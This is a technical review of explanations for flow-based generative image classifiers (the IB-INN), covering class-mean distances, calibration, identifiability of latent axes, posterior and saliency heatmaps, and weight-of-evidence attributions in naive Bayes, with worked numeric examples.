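Stopping the integral at a confidence of 0.9999 instead of 1 gives 0.049 for a distance of 3.5 and 0.037 for 4.0. These round to the published values, so a numerical cutoff is the likely cause. The cutoff makes almost no difference for similar classes such as the two cats, but it nearly doubles the uncertainty between very different classes.

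The distances also depend partly on the amount of label smoothing, which Mackowiak and colleagues set to 0.05. The target probability is then about 0.95 for the correct class and 0.00005 for each of the others, so the target log odds are 9.85. For a typical code, the log odds against another class average Δμ²/2, because t averages Δμ/2. Setting this average equal to 9.85 gives a distance Δμ of 4.4, slightly above the top of the published scale.

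This rough estimate suggests that the smoothing largely determines how far apart unrelated classes are. With smoothing of 0.001, the same calculation gives 5.3. It is safer to say only that tabby cats are closer to tiger cats than to ambulances, without reading much into how far they are from ambulances.

### Does the latent space improve calibration?

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Mackowiak and colleagues measured the overconfidence error, which covers only predictions made with at least 99.7% confidence. At most 0.3% of these should be wrong, and the score is the actual error rate divided by 0.3%.

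| Model | Overconfidence error | Wrong among highly confident predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Flow, β = 1 | 3.87 | 1.2% |
| Flow, β = ∞ | 5.12 | 1.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 6.75 | 2.0% |

All the models are overconfident, but the flows are less so. The more common expected calibration error is 0.16% or 0.17% for every model, so it hardly distinguishes them. About 990 of the 1,000 classes usually get almost no probability, and these dominate the average.

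The flow at β = ∞ has essentially the same loss as a ResNet, so Mackowiak and colleagues conclude that its lower overconfidence must come from how the model is built. They conjecture that the structure of the latent space is responsible. Similar classes overlap, so a decision between them has some uncertainty built in.

A weakness of this conjecture is that the overlap limits confidence only if the codes stay where the Gaussians have high density. Since the log odds are Δμ · t, the network can become arbitrarily confident when distinguishing tabby from tiger cats by producing codes with a large t. At β = ∞, the loss has no term that keeps the codes close to the Gaussians, so the overlap doesn't guarantee uncertainty.

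Label smoothing is another possible cause, because it discourages extreme confidence. Mackowiak and colleagues used it for the flows but do not report using it for the ResNet. Training a ResNet with the same smoothing would test this.

Ardizzone and colleagues give a different reason to expect better calibration from generative classifiers. A discriminative classifier learns the posterior most accurately near the decision boundary. Far from the boundary, errors in the posterior barely change the loss, so training does little to correct them. Predictions with 99.7% confidence are far from the boundary by definition. This could explain why β = 1 does better than β = ∞, but not why β = ∞ does better than the ResNet.

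### The same posterior from a softmax layer

How much of this depends on the classifier being generative? Expanding the squared distance gives

−½ ‖z − μ_y‖² = −½ ‖z‖² + μ_y · z − ½ ‖μ_y‖²

The term −½ ‖z‖² is the same for every class, so it cancels in the posterior. The remaining score for each class is w_y · z + b_y, with weights w_y = μ_y and bias b_y = −½ ‖μ_y‖² + log p(y). A softmax layer, the standard last layer of a discriminative network, computes its logits from the features in the same form.

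The conversion also works in reverse. Any softmax layer gives the same posterior as a Gaussian classifier with means w_y and priors proportional to exp(b_y + ½ ‖w_y‖²). Someone could therefore treat the last-layer weight vectors of an ordinary ResNet as class means and draw the same kind of plot. A feed-forward model can produce the numbers for such a plot, but nothing in its training gives them a scale. This description is more accurate than Mackowiak and colleagues' claim that a feed-forward model can't show class similarities in this way because it has no latent space that embeds the data as theirs does.

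Doubling all the features and halving all the weights leaves the posterior unchanged for every image but halves the distances between the weight vectors. In a flow trained to match unit-variance Gaussians, doubling the codes would give them the wrong variance and worsen the likelihood.

Zhuang and colleagues developed explanations for a discriminative classifier that is also invertible, which makes it possible to separate the benefits of invertibility from those of learning densities. Their network ends in a linear layer, so the boundary between two classes is flat in feature space. In *Invertible Network for Classification and Biomarker Selection for ASD* (Zhuang, Dvornek and colleagues, 2019), they find the nearest point on that boundary,

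z_p = z − (w · z + b) w / ‖w‖²

and run the network backwards to get the corresponding input x_p. The difference x − x_p is the explanation. To score individual input features, they multiply this difference by the gradient of the output and take absolute values.

They used the method on brain scans from 530 people with autism and 505 without. Each input was a set of 19,900 correlations between the activity of pairs of brain regions. The network classified 71% of people correctly, compared with 70% for an earlier deep network. They then used only the 10% of correlations with the highest scores to predict six measures of social difficulty. The predictions correlated with the true measures at 0.18 to 0.42, compared with −0.03 to 0.38 with all 19,900.

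This suggests that the scores find useful features. However, Zhuang and colleagues averaged the scores over the whole dataset before selecting features, so the people in the test sets appear to have influenced the selection. Features can also predict well even if the network didn't use them in the way the explanation describes.

The pictures are easier to judge. In *Decision Explanation and Feature Importance for Invertible Networks* (2019), Zhuang, Dvornek and colleagues trained an invertible network to classify handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy. When they moved the latent code of an 8 to the boundary between 8 and 3, the left half of the digit faded. When they moved the code of a 7 to the boundary between 7 and 2, a line appeared at the bottom. Both changes make sense, even though the network never learned a density.

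The "nearest" point in this method depends on the units of the features, a weakness that learning a density does address. Suppose a classifier has two features and its boundary is z₁ + z₂ = 0. The nearest boundary point to (2, 2) is (0, 0), so the explanation is that both features are 2 units too high. If the network had instead learned the second feature on a scale three times as large, with a weight one third as big, its predictions would be identical. But the nearest boundary point, converted back to the original units, would be (−1.6, 1.6), so the explanation would attribute the prediction almost entirely to the first feature.

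The discriminative loss doesn't favour either scale. A flow classifier's loss does favour one, because it requires unit variance in every direction. The generative reading therefore adds a scale for measuring distances to an explanation that an invertible discriminative network could already give. The usefulness of this scale depends on how well the codes follow the Gaussians, and they follow them less closely as β rises.

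### What the densities fix and what they leave open

The distance between two class means has a meaning that doesn't depend on the latent space at all. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how different two distributions are. It is the average log likelihood ratio in favour of the first distribution, for samples from the first distribution. For two of the model's classes it is

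KL(p(x|y), p(x|y′)) = Δμ²/2

This follows from the log odds, which average Δμ²/2 for codes from class y. An invertible map does not change a KL divergence, so the formula describes the model's distributions of both images and codes. For tabby and tiger cats, it gives 1.4, so a typical tabby image that the model generates is about four times as likely under "tabby" as under "tiger cat". Any two flow classifiers that assign the same densities to all images must have the same distances between their class means, even if they arrange their codes differently.

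The same is true of t. The log likelihood ratio between two classes is Δμ · t, so the densities of an image under the two classes determine where its code lies along the line between their means. The horizontal axis of the decision plots therefore shows a real property of the model. But if the model's densities are poor, they can misrepresent how much real tabbies and tiger cats overlap.

Much less is fixed outside these directions. A thousand class means can differ in at most 999 dimensions. In the remaining 149,529 dimensions, every class has the same standard Gaussian, and any transformation that preserves this Gaussian leaves every likelihood and prediction unchanged. Rotations preserve it, and so do more complicated transformations, such as a spiral that turns points by different angles depending on their distance from the centre. This distorts the space without changing the distribution.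 *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (2026) uses a spiral to show that a Gaussian distribution alone does not identify the underlying variables.

This is a problem for explanations that move a code to a decision boundary and then inspect the resulting image. The network could rotate the 149,529 unused coordinates by an angle that depends on t without changing any of the densities, and moving the code to the boundary would then produce a different image. The densities determine how far the code has to move, but they do not fully determine the resulting image.

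*Complete or Sparse* (2026) proves that a sufficiently flexible discriminative network trained with the usual classification loss recovers the underlying variables up to linear mixing in the directions that the last layer uses. Its features can be arbitrary in other directions. A flow classifier similarly leaves its features undetermined in the directions that don't affect the class. In the directions that do, it also determines lengths and angles, which a general linear mixing can distort.

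### Can single axes mean anything?

An explanation such as "the model chose 7 because the top stroke is straight" would be much more informative than a distance. It would require a direction in latent space that corresponds to the straightness of the stroke, which a disentangled representation might have.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that learning a disentangled representation from unlabelled data is impossible without further assumptions. If a distribution has independent coordinates, they can be remixed in infinitely many ways that make each new coordinate depend on all the old ones but leave the overall distribution unchanged. The data alone therefore cannot determine which coordinates are the original ones.

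They also trained more than 12,000 models on seven datasets of simple objects, using six methods meant to encourage disentanglement. The random seed and the settings mattered more than the method. Some models were well disentangled, but there seemed to be no way to identify them without knowing the true factors.

Class labels can help a model recover the true latent variables. In *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019) studied models in which the distribution of the latent variables changes with a known condition, such as the class. ICA stands for independent component analysis, which means recovering independent sources from a mixture. Khemakhem and colleagues proved that if the distributions change enough between conditions, the model recovers the true latent variables up to a linear map. Their proof covers flows as well as variational autoencoders.

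Removing the linear map, so that each learned coordinate matches one true variable, requires stronger conditions. It is possible if the variables are Gaussian and both their means and variances change between classes. But Khemakhem and colleagues identify one case where it is impossible. If the variables are Gaussian and only their means change, rotating the latent space gives an equally good model. The IB-INN falls under this case because all its classes have unit variance, so its likelihood cannot distinguish meaningful axes from rotated ones.

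One of their experiments helps in judging whether a generative loss is worth using. They created data in which a single variable was enough to identify the class. A method that learns by classification reached high accuracy without separating the variables, because it needed only that one. The generative model did separate them, because it had to account for all the data.

#### Readable axes for handwritten digits

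Sorrenson, Rother and Köthe (2020), in *Disentanglement by Nonlinear ICA with General Incompressible-flow Networks (GIN)*, built a flow that meets the condition on variances. Each class has its own mean and variance along every axis. The flow also preserves volume (its Jacobian determinant is always one), so it can't shrink an important coordinate without stretching another. The standard deviation of a coordinate then indicates how much that coordinate contributes to the data.

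The first test of GIN used artificial data with two informative variables and eight small noise variables, mixed by a random network. GIN found the two informative variables and identified the other eight as noise. It failed when the classes were too far apart, because it then split a variable shared across classes into several. This is awkward for classification, which benefits from classes that are far apart. More data helped when the gaps were not too large.

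They then trained GIN on 240,000 handwritten digits from the EMNIST dataset. Of GIN's 784 latent coordinates, 22 visibly changed the digits. The eight with the largest standard deviations affected every digit, controlling properties such as slant, line thickness and height. The other 14 had local effects. One changed only the lower right stroke of a 2, and another changed the top left stroke of 2, 3 and 7.

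These results went beyond what the theory guarantees. Identifying n variables with changing means and variances requires 2n + 1 classes, so with ten digits the theory covers only four variables. Width was also somewhat mixed up with slant. Nobody knows the true factors behind handwriting, so the evidence is that the 22 coordinates looked meaningful to the researchers. The model also never generated a 7 with a crossbar, although about 5% of the sevens in the data have one.

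A meaningful axis also may not explain a decision. GIN's most prominent coordinates affect all digits more or less equally, so many of them probably do little to distinguish one digit from another. Slant, for example, strongly affects how a 7 looks but does little to explain why it is a 7. The local coordinates seem more promising, but Sorrenson and colleagues did not test GIN as a classifier.

#### Newer results on identifiability

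Several papers from 2026 extend this theory to other kinds of models, where the rotation is still undetermined. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* studies a network that learns by predicting the codes of related inputs instead of their pixels. If the true variables are Gaussian, the network recovers them up to a rotation. *Understanding Self-Supervised Learning via Latent Distribution Matching* proves a similar result for models that make Gaussian predictions, with recovery up to an affine map (a linear map plus a shift).

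*Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) requires the model to behave locally like a linear map that keeps the axes at right angles. The only remaining ambiguity is one constant rotation, which is also eliminated if at most one of the variables is Gaussian. The IB-INN doesn't meet this condition because it makes at least 149,529 of its coordinates Gaussian by design.

*DSReg* (2026) keeps the Gaussian variables and uses the pattern of which variables depend on which others to choose the right rotation. This leaves only the order and signs of the axes undetermined. A classifier for single photographs has no obvious source of information about these dependencies.

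These results all concern ideal models. *I Don't Need u* (2021) lists the assumptions behind Khemakhem and colleagues' theory for variational autoencoders, including infinite data, an infinitely flexible network and training that finds the best possible solution. A real network can do worse than the theory guarantees or, like GIN, better.

The IB-INN's equal variances keep its decision plots simple, but they also prevent its axes from having a meaning of their own. Class-specific variances, as in GIN, might make the axes more meaningful but would complicate the explanations by distance. The term −½ ‖z‖² would no longer cancel, because each class would scale it differently. The boundaries would become curved, the model would no longer always choose the class with the nearest mean, and a single number could no longer describe the separation between two classes.

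## Heatmaps that add up to the class probability

A distance to a class mean describes the whole image, so it can't show whether a model predicted "bow tie" because of the bow tie or because of the suit behind it. Mackowiak and colleagues address this with a posterior heatmap, which divides a class's log probability among the cells of a 7 by 7 grid. Grad-CAM and other post-hoc methods also highlight influential regions, but Mackowiak and colleagues describe their map as only "a different way of representing the model output".

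### Splitting the distance over a grid

The IB-INN's final step is a discrete cosine transform (DCT), which turns each 7 by 7 feature map into a scaled average and 48 other numbers. Because the DCT is invertible, running it in reverse maps the latent code and the class means back to the 7 by 7 grid, where each cell holds 3,072 numbers.

The transform also preserves distances. With only two cells, it would replace their values a and b with (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2. Values of 3 and 1 become 2.83 and 1.41, and the squares add up to 10 both before and after. The same holds for 49 cells, so the squared distance from the code to a class mean is exactly the sum of 49 smaller squared distances:

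‖z − μ_y‖² = Σ_c ‖u_c − m_{y,c}‖²

Here u_c is the image's feature vector in cell c, and m_{y,c} is the part of the class mean for that cell. The class means differ mostly in the averages, which are the same in every cell. The model therefore compares every cell with nearly the same "bow tie" vector, wherever the bow tie is.

### Dividing up the denominator

Write d_{y,c} for the distance in one cell and d_y for the distance in the full latent space. With equal priors, the log posterior is

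log p(y|x) = −½ Σ_c d_{y,c}² − T,  where T = log Σ_k exp(−½ d_k²)

The first term is already a sum over cells. T, the logarithm of the denominator in Bayes' rule, is not, because it mixes the total distances of all the classes. To get a map that adds up to the log posterior, someone has to decide how much of T to subtract in each cell:

Q_{y,c} = −½ d_{y,c}² − T_c,  with Σ_c T_c = T

Any numbers T_c with the right sum will do. (The published formula makes them sum to the denominator itself, but the result is only correct if they sum to its logarithm.)

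An example with a two-cell grid and two classes shows how much this choice matters. Class A has squared distances of 2 and 6 in the two cells, and class B has 6 and 4. Half the total is 4 for A and 5 for B, so the posterior of A is 1/(1 + e^(−1)), or 0.731, and T is −3.687. An even split subtracts −1.843 from each cell. Class A then gets −1 + 1.843 = 0.84 in cell 1 and −3 + 1.843 = −1.16 in cell 2. These add up to −0.31, the logarithm of 0.731. With this split, cell 1 looks like the reason for choosing A.

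Splitting T into −0.687 and −3 is just as valid. Class A then gets −0.31 and 0, which have the same sum as before, but cell 2 is now the brighter one even though the image, the model and the prediction are unchanged.

Subtracting one class's map from the other's removes the problem, because T_c is the same for both classes and cancels. The map of A against B is +2 in cell 1 and −1 in cell 2 under every split. These values sum to 1, the log odds of A against B. Cell 1 favours A more strongly than cell 2 favours B, so A is more probable.

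#### The rule for contrast

Mackowiak and colleagues acknowledge this freedom. They tried the even split, but the differences between classes were hard to see because variation shared by all classes was much larger.

The reason is the difference in scale between the distances and the log odds. If a code follows its class's Gaussian, half the squared distance in a cell averages 1,536, with a standard deviation of about 39 from cell to cell. For the paper's photograph of a bow tie, the model gives a posterior of 93.8% for "bow tie" and 4.1% for "suit". The log odds between these classes are 3.1, an average of only 0.06 per cell.

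In the doctoral thesis *Conditional Invertible Generative Models for Supervised Problems*, Ardizzone found the same imbalance when ranking test images by their latent likelihood. The ranking picked out the same ten extreme images without the directions that separate the classes, because those directions contributed too little to the likelihood to matter.

To improve the contrast, Mackowiak and colleagues divide T unevenly:

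T_c = T · (r_c + 0.03) / Σ_j (r_j + 0.03)

They define r_c as the log likelihood of the cell with the classes summed out, "normalized to the [0,1]-range". That phrase could mean stretching the values so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, or dividing them all by the value of largest magnitude. In the two-cell example, the two readings give very different maps:

| How T is divided | A, cell 1 | A, cell 2 | B, cell 1 | B, cell 2 |
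|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly | 0.84 | −1.16 | −1.16 | −0.16 |
| −0.687 and −3 | −0.31 | 0.00 | −2.31 | 1.00 |
| Contrast rule, values stretched | 2.58 | −2.90 | 0.58 | −1.90 |
| Contrast rule, values divided | 0.48 | −0.79 | −1.52 | 0.21 |

If the values are stretched, both classes' maps are bright in cell 1, even though that cell is evidence against B. Dividing the values gives a more sensible picture, with A bright in cell 1 and B bright in cell 2. Division is also more likely to have produced the published images. For a typical ImageNet code, T is about −75,000, and stretching would add between-cell differences of more than 1,000 to every class's map.

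The sum is exact, but how a single-class map looks depends on a rule chosen for contrast after training. The caption to the published examples somewhat confusingly describes the sum of the bright areas as the class prediction. The sum must also include the dark cells, and it gives the logarithm of the probability. In the even split, the bright cell alone would give A a "probability" of e^0.84, or about 2.3, which is above 1.

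A map that compares one class with another needs no such rule, so it is safer to show. It requires choosing the second class, but the answer to "why a limpkin and not a vulture?" should depend on that choice.

#### The same sum in an ordinary network

The value of the pairwise map in cell c is

(m_{A,c} − m_{B,c}) · (u_c − ½ (m_{A,c} + m_{B,c}))

This is a linear function of the cell's features, and it is the same function in every cell when the class means differ only in their averages. A ResNet can also apply the same linear function to every cell. *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (Karjauv, 2026) points out that when a network averages its final grid and then applies a linear layer, applying the layer to each cell before averaging gives the same logits.

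The difference between two classes' logits therefore also splits exactly across the cells of a ResNet's grid. A map of a single class's log posterior would again require dividing up a denominator shared by all the classes. Exact addition comes from the linear arithmetic at the end of the network and doesn't require a generative model. The flow adds a likelihood for each cell, which is the basis of its other heatmap.

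### The saliency heatmap

The saliency heatmap has no target class. For each cell, it shows

−log Σ_y p(y) p(u_c|y)

where p(u_c|y) is the Gaussian density of the cell's features under class y. The value is high when the features are far from what the model expects under any class. Mackowiak and colleagues interpret it as the amount of information in that part of the image. Unlike the saliency maps commonly used for discriminative networks, it doesn't measure influence on the prediction. A strange patch of background could be very bright without favouring any class.

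The values in this map don't quite add up to the image's negative log-likelihood, although the paper describes the map as a spatial decomposition of the likelihood. In the two-cell example, leaving out the Gaussian constants as the paper does, the cells get 1.57 and 2.38, which add up to 3.95, while −log p(z) is 4.38. They differ because the model sums over classes for the whole image, so all the cells must share one class, while the map sums over classes separately in each cell, as if one cell could come from A and the other from B. The gap is probably small compared with the total on real images.

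Leaving out the Jacobian term of the likelihood is more serious. Ardizzone found that this term causes the large difference in likelihood between highly textured and smooth images. The saliency heatmap can therefore show which cells have unusual codes, but not which parts of the photograph make its overall likelihood high or low.

### Which part of the image a cell describes

The map for an image 224 pixels wide has 7 cells across, so each cell covers a square 32 pixels wide in the photograph. The only reason to read a cell as describing the pixels beneath it is that the network's convolutions compute each value from a neighbourhood of pixels. Nothing in the likelihood links a cell to those pixels, so rotating the latent space to mix the cells would change the maps but leave every likelihood unchanged.

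In the IB-INN, the neighbourhood that could affect a cell, called the maximum receptive field, is 538 pixels wide, compared with 426 for ResNet-50. Both are wider than the image. However, Mackowiak and colleagues found that for β of 4 or less, the region with a strong influence, called the effective receptive field, is only about 64 pixels wide.

That is still twice the width of the square drawn for the cell. It is also wider than downsampling alone would produce, because going from 224 to 7 takes five halvings, not the six that Mackowiak and colleagues count. But the response is fairly local, so a bright cell on a dog's head probably reflects something near the head.

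At high β, the region is about 1.25 times as wide as a ResNet's, which is consistent with the larger maximum receptive field. The cells of the more accurate models therefore correspond less closely to particular places in the image. Readers need to know β to judge how precisely a map's edges mark locations in the image.

Studies of other networks show that the overlay can mislead. In *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations* (2023), Sacha, Jura and colleagues tested classifiers that compare cells of a late grid with learned prototypes. They drew a box around the region that best matched a prototype, then altered only the pixels outside it to weaken the match. In one example, the match fell by 75%. *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (2023) found that in most of the architectures used for such classifiers, every cell depends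 on every pixel.

A cell's region may not even be centred beneath it. In deep face-recognition networks, *FAME* (2026) found that cells at the top of the grid collected information from the middle of the face. Mackowiak and colleagues measured only a central cell, so their result doesn't rule out a similar shift near the edges. They used gradients, which describe average sensitivity to small changes, whereas Sacha and colleagues searched for the most damaging ones. An IB-INN with low β would probably do better than the prototype networks on Sacha and colleagues' test, but this is untested.

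### The published examples

Mackowiak and colleagues illustrate the posterior heatmap with three photographs, each with maps for three classes:

| True class | Posteriors | Their reading of the maps |
|---|---|---|
| Bow tie | bow tie 93.8%, suit 4.1%, sunglasses 1.1% | The bow tie and sunglasses are localized, and the suit covers a large area |
| Limpkin (a wading bird) | limpkin 33.1%, vulture 23.3%, bald eagle 2.7% | The head indicates a limpkin, and the feathers an eagle or vulture |
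| Rottweiler | Rottweiler 92.1%, Appenzeller 3.5%, soccer ball 0.9% | The two dog breeds share one area, and the ball is separate |

The limpkin map is the most informative because it suggests why the prediction is uncertain. The log odds of limpkin against vulture are only 0.35, so the evidence from the head and the feathers almost cancels out. The Rottweiler and Appenzeller maps show where the model detects a dog, but not which features separate the breeds.

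The appendix to Mackowiak and colleagues' paper shows ten more photographs, two of which the model misclassifies. It labels a picture of binoculars "macaque" with 69.5% confidence, giving "binoculars" 12.0%, and it labels a barrel "bucket" with 38.1%.

This qualitative evidence consists of thirteen images and Mackowiak and colleagues' descriptions of them, with no score for how often the maps highlight the right object. They also sometimes claim more than the maps can show. For example, they write that the bird's head "causes" the classification as a limpkin, but to establish this they would need to change the head and see whether the prediction changes.

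The model's own assumptions give another reason to be careful with individual cells. Suppose two classes differ only in their means, which are 4 units apart, the top of the published colour scale. For an image that follows the first class's Gaussian, the log odds average 8, or 0.16 per cell. The per-cell values have a standard deviation of 0.57, so about 39% of the cells would favour the wrong class, in a random pattern. The features of real photographs are unlikely to be as independent between cells as this calculation assumes. A compact bright patch over an object would be a sign of dependence, but a single bright cell could easily be noise.

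### What a quantitative test would measure

Ardizzone's thesis repeats the same three examples without adding a score, and no quantitative test of the IB-INN's heatmaps seems to have followed. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) shows what such a test could look like, using other networks. It scores fifteen attribution methods on whether their maps identify the pixels the classifier relies on, highlight the object instead of the background, and change when the class to be explained changes. The first test deletes the top-ranked pixels and measures how quickly the predicted probability falls.

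## Adding up likelihood ratios feature by feature

The pairwise heatmap splits the log odds over the cells of a latent grid, which correspond only loosely to places in the photograph. Naive Bayes can split the log odds more directly, over the input features. It treats the features as independent within each class, so the likelihood ratio between two classes is a product with one factor per feature.

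Suppose an email filter has to choose between "spam" and "genuine", which are equally common, and it looks at three words that an email contains:

| Word | Frequency in spam relative to genuine email | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| "prize" | 4 | +1.386 |
| "meeting" | 0.5 | −0.693 |
| "claim" | 3 | +1.099 |
| All three | 6 | +1.792 |

The odds of spam are 4 × 0.5 × 3, or 6 to 1, which gives a posterior of 0.857. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum with one term for each word. "Prize" and "claim" count towards spam, and "meeting" counts against it. The filter decides by adding up these same terms, and each term belongs to a readable word, which is easier to interpret than a latent coordinate.

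### Weight of evidence

The statistician I. J. Good popularized the name "weight of evidence" for the logarithm of a likelihood ratio. For evidence e, a hypothesis h and a rival hypothesis h′, it is

woe(h/h′ : e) = log [p(e|h) / p(e|h′)] = log [p(h|e) / p(h′|e)] − log [p(h) / p(h′)]

The second form follows from Bayes' rule and describes how far the evidence moves the log odds from their starting point. If a fever is twice as likely in people with flu as in people without it, a fever doubles the odds of flu, however common flu is. The fever's weight is then log 2, or 0.69.

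In *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*, Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues (2021) used this quantity to explain classifiers. They cite Good's proof that, up to a constant factor, it is the only measure that depends just on the two likelihoods, determines the posterior given the prior, and adds up over separate pieces of evidence. They also chose it because research suggests that people explain by contrast (why flu and not a cold?) and in several simple steps.

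Another advantage is that the prior gets its own term. If only one email in 20 is spam, the three words still contribute 1.792, but the posterior is 0.24 and the filter should classify the email as genuine. Showing only the posterior would hide the separate effects of the prior and the words, which matters because people are known to neglect base rates when they reason about probabilities.

With many classes, a list of weights for the predicted class against all the others would be hard to interpret, so Alvarez-Melis and colleagues rule out classes in stages. An explanation of a flu diagnosis might first give the evidence for viral diseases over bacterial ones and then for flu over other viral diseases. When there are many features, they suggest showing only the large weights and mention Good's threshold of 2. None of the weights for the three words in the spam example would reach that threshold,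 although together the words raise the probability from 0.5 to 0.857.

Ten machine learning practitioners tried the method, using it to answer questions about a model that sorted news articles into six categories. Seven struggled with prior probabilities during the tutorial, and two gave wrong answers because they confused a negative weight with a negative value of the feature. But seven answered accurately when the questions required the staged explanations. Ten people are too few to draw statistical conclusions, but the study suggests that people need some teaching to understand log odds.

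The model in that study was a random forest, which does not compute p(x|y). To explain such a model, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues fit a separate likelihood model to its predictions, so the explanation depends on how good that second model is. They tested the estimates on artificial data and found them accurate, but the classifier and the estimator both assumed independent features, so the test could not reveal errors caused by that assumption. A generative classifier already has the likelihoods, and Alvarez-Melis and colleagues list this situation as one of the clearest cases for using weight of evidence.

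Conti, Daka and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Alignment and Stability of Feature Importance Explanations via Weight of Evidence*, found few other uses of the idea in explainable AI. They use it to evaluate explanations instead of producing them. The evidence consists of repeated runs of LIME or SHAP (another attribution method), and the hypothesis is that certain features matter.

### What the independence assumption costs

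Suppose that every email containing "prize" also contains "claim", as in "claim your prize". "Prize" appears in 20% of spam and 5% of genuine email, and "claim" appears in 30% and 10%, so the ratios are still 4 and 3. But "claim" adds no information when "prize" is present. If "meeting" is independent of both, the correct odds are 4 × 0.5, or 2 to 1, and the correct posterior is 0.667. Naive Bayes also multiplies by the 3 for "claim", which counts the same phrase twice and gives a posterior of 0.857.

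The explanation is still faithful, because the filter did add 1.099 for "claim". The mistake is in the filter's model of email, so the weights can describe the filter accurately while being misleading about spam.

The same problem affects an example in an earlier workshop paper, *Weight of Evidence as a Basis for Human-Oriented Explanations* (Alvarez-Melis, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2019). The example uses a Gaussian naive Bayes classifier trained on 30 measurements of cells from breast tissue, grouped into ten attributes. For one sample, the prior, the radius and the area all counted slightly against cancer, but concavity and compactness counted so strongly for it that the model predicted "malignant". Radius and area are nearly the same measurement, so the model counted cell size at least twice, which a doctor would not learn from the bar chart of weights.

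#### Weights and Shapley values

Shapley values, which SHAP estimates, divide a prediction among its features by averaging the effect of adding each feature over every possible order. Lemaire and Clérot (2026), in *From Log-Odds to Shapley Values*, show that for naive Bayes with two classes, these values are almost the same as the weights of evidence:

Shapley value of a feature = its weight − the average weight of that feature in a reference population

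The result also holds if the classifier multiplies each feature's term by a learned importance. The subtracted average is the same for every input, so the difference between two inputs is the same on both scales. This explains why *An Efficient Shapley Value Computation for the Naive Bayes Classifier* (2023) could find the two measures in "fair agreement" on ten datasets even though they are not equal.

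The shift can matter a great deal for a single input. If a feature's weight averages 0.8 in the population, a value with a weight of 0.5 has a Shapley value of −0.3. The Shapley value is negative even though the feature favours the class, because it favours the class less than it does on average. A Shapley value of zero therefore doesn't mean that the feature's value is equally likely under both classes, as a weight of evidence of zero does.

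With more than two classes, Lemaire and Clérot compare each class with all the others combined. They note that this requires also assuming that the features are independent within the combined group. That assumption can fail badly even when the features are exactly independent within each class, as naive Bayes assumes. For example, an email classifier might have three equally common classes. In class A, each of two words appears in half the emails. In class B, the first word appears in 90% and the second in 10%, and in class C these percentages are reversed.

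An email with both words has a likelihood of 0.25 under A and 0.09 under each of B and C, so the posterior of A is 0.58. But each word appears in half the emails in A and in half of those in B and C combined, so both words get a weight of zero for A against the rest, as if they had no influence on the prediction. Comparing A with B alone avoids this. The weights are then −0.588 and +1.609, which sum exactly to the log likelihood ratio of 1.022.

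### Evidence from stations that recorded nothing

The assumption that features are independent is easier to defend if the model includes whatever they have in common. *Expert-Guided Class-Conditional Goodness-of-Fit Scores for Interpretable Classification with Informative Missingness* (Cohen, Steinberg and colleagues, 2026) presents such a model for monitoring compliance with the nuclear test ban treaty. An automatic system combines signals from 45 seismic stations into candidate events, and experts later reject more than 58% of these as false.

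The model estimates an event's location, depth, time and magnitude, then uses the physics of seismic waves to calculate how likely each station was to detect it. Given those estimates, it treats the stations as independent. The log likelihood of a candidate event then splits into four parts:

- the probability that the stations with a signal would detect the event
- the probability that the silent stations would miss it
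- the fit of the arrival times
- the fit of the amplitudes

The part for silent stations is the most interesting for explanation. Experts often reject an event because a nearby station should have recorded it but didn't. A method that scores only the signals present cannot represent this reason.

The parts also improve the decisions. Cohen and colleagues set each classifier to keep 95% of the genuine events and measured how many false ones it rejected. Logistic regression on simple summaries, such as magnitude and the number of stations, rejected 30% of the false events. Adding the fit of arrival times and amplitudes raised this to 35%, and adding the terms for detections and silences raised it to 59%. A random forest that used the raw pattern of detections rejected 64%, but it is much harder to explain.

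However, these scores are no longer weights of evidence, because Cohen and colleagues model only genuine events. False ones are too varied to describe, so there is no second likelihood to form a ratio with. They also divide each part by the number of stations it covers, then use logistic regression to weight the parts. The final decision is therefore discriminative, although its inputs come from a generative model. This compromise is attractive where experts can describe one class well, but the explanation has to include the regression coefficients as well as the scores.

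### The chain rule and the order of the features

The sum does not actually require independence. By the chain rule of probability, any likelihood is a product in which each feature is predicted from the ones before it, so for two classes a and b

log [p(x|a) / p(x|b)] = Σ_i log [p(x_i | x_1, …, x_{i−1}, a) / p(x_i | x_1, …, x_{i−1}, b)]

This is exact for every model. It also holds when a or b is a group of classes, which fixes the failure in the three-class example. Autoregressive models, which predict a text or an image one piece at a time, already compute these conditional probabilities.

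The cost is that a feature's share now depends on its position. In the emails where "prize" never appears without "claim", there are several ways to divide the evidence from the two words:

| Method | "prize" | "claim" | Constant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 1.386 | 1.099 | 0 | 2.485 |
| Chain rule, "prize" first | 1.386 | 0 | 0 | 1.386 |
| Chain rule, "claim" first | 0.288 | 1.099 | 0 | 1.386 |
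| Average of the two orders | 0.837 | 0.549 | 0 | 1.386 |
| Logistic regression | 0.693 | 0.944 | −0.251 | 1.386 |

Every method except naive Bayes gives the correct total, but each divides it differently among the features. "Claim" gets no credit when it comes after "prize", which makes it fully predictable, but gets most of the credit when it comes first. A low score can therefore mean either that a feature is irrelevant or that earlier features already supplied the same evidence.

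A feature can also get a larger weight when it is added later. In the three-class example, only the combination of the two words is evidence for A against the rest, so whichever word is added first gets a weight of zero and the other gets the whole 1.022.

As the last row shows, a discriminative classifier with enough data would also learn the correct posterior here and provide one number per word, but it can't justify interpreting those numbers as likelihood ratios. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2021) point out that reading a regression term as the weight of evidence of its feature requires assuming that the features do not interact.

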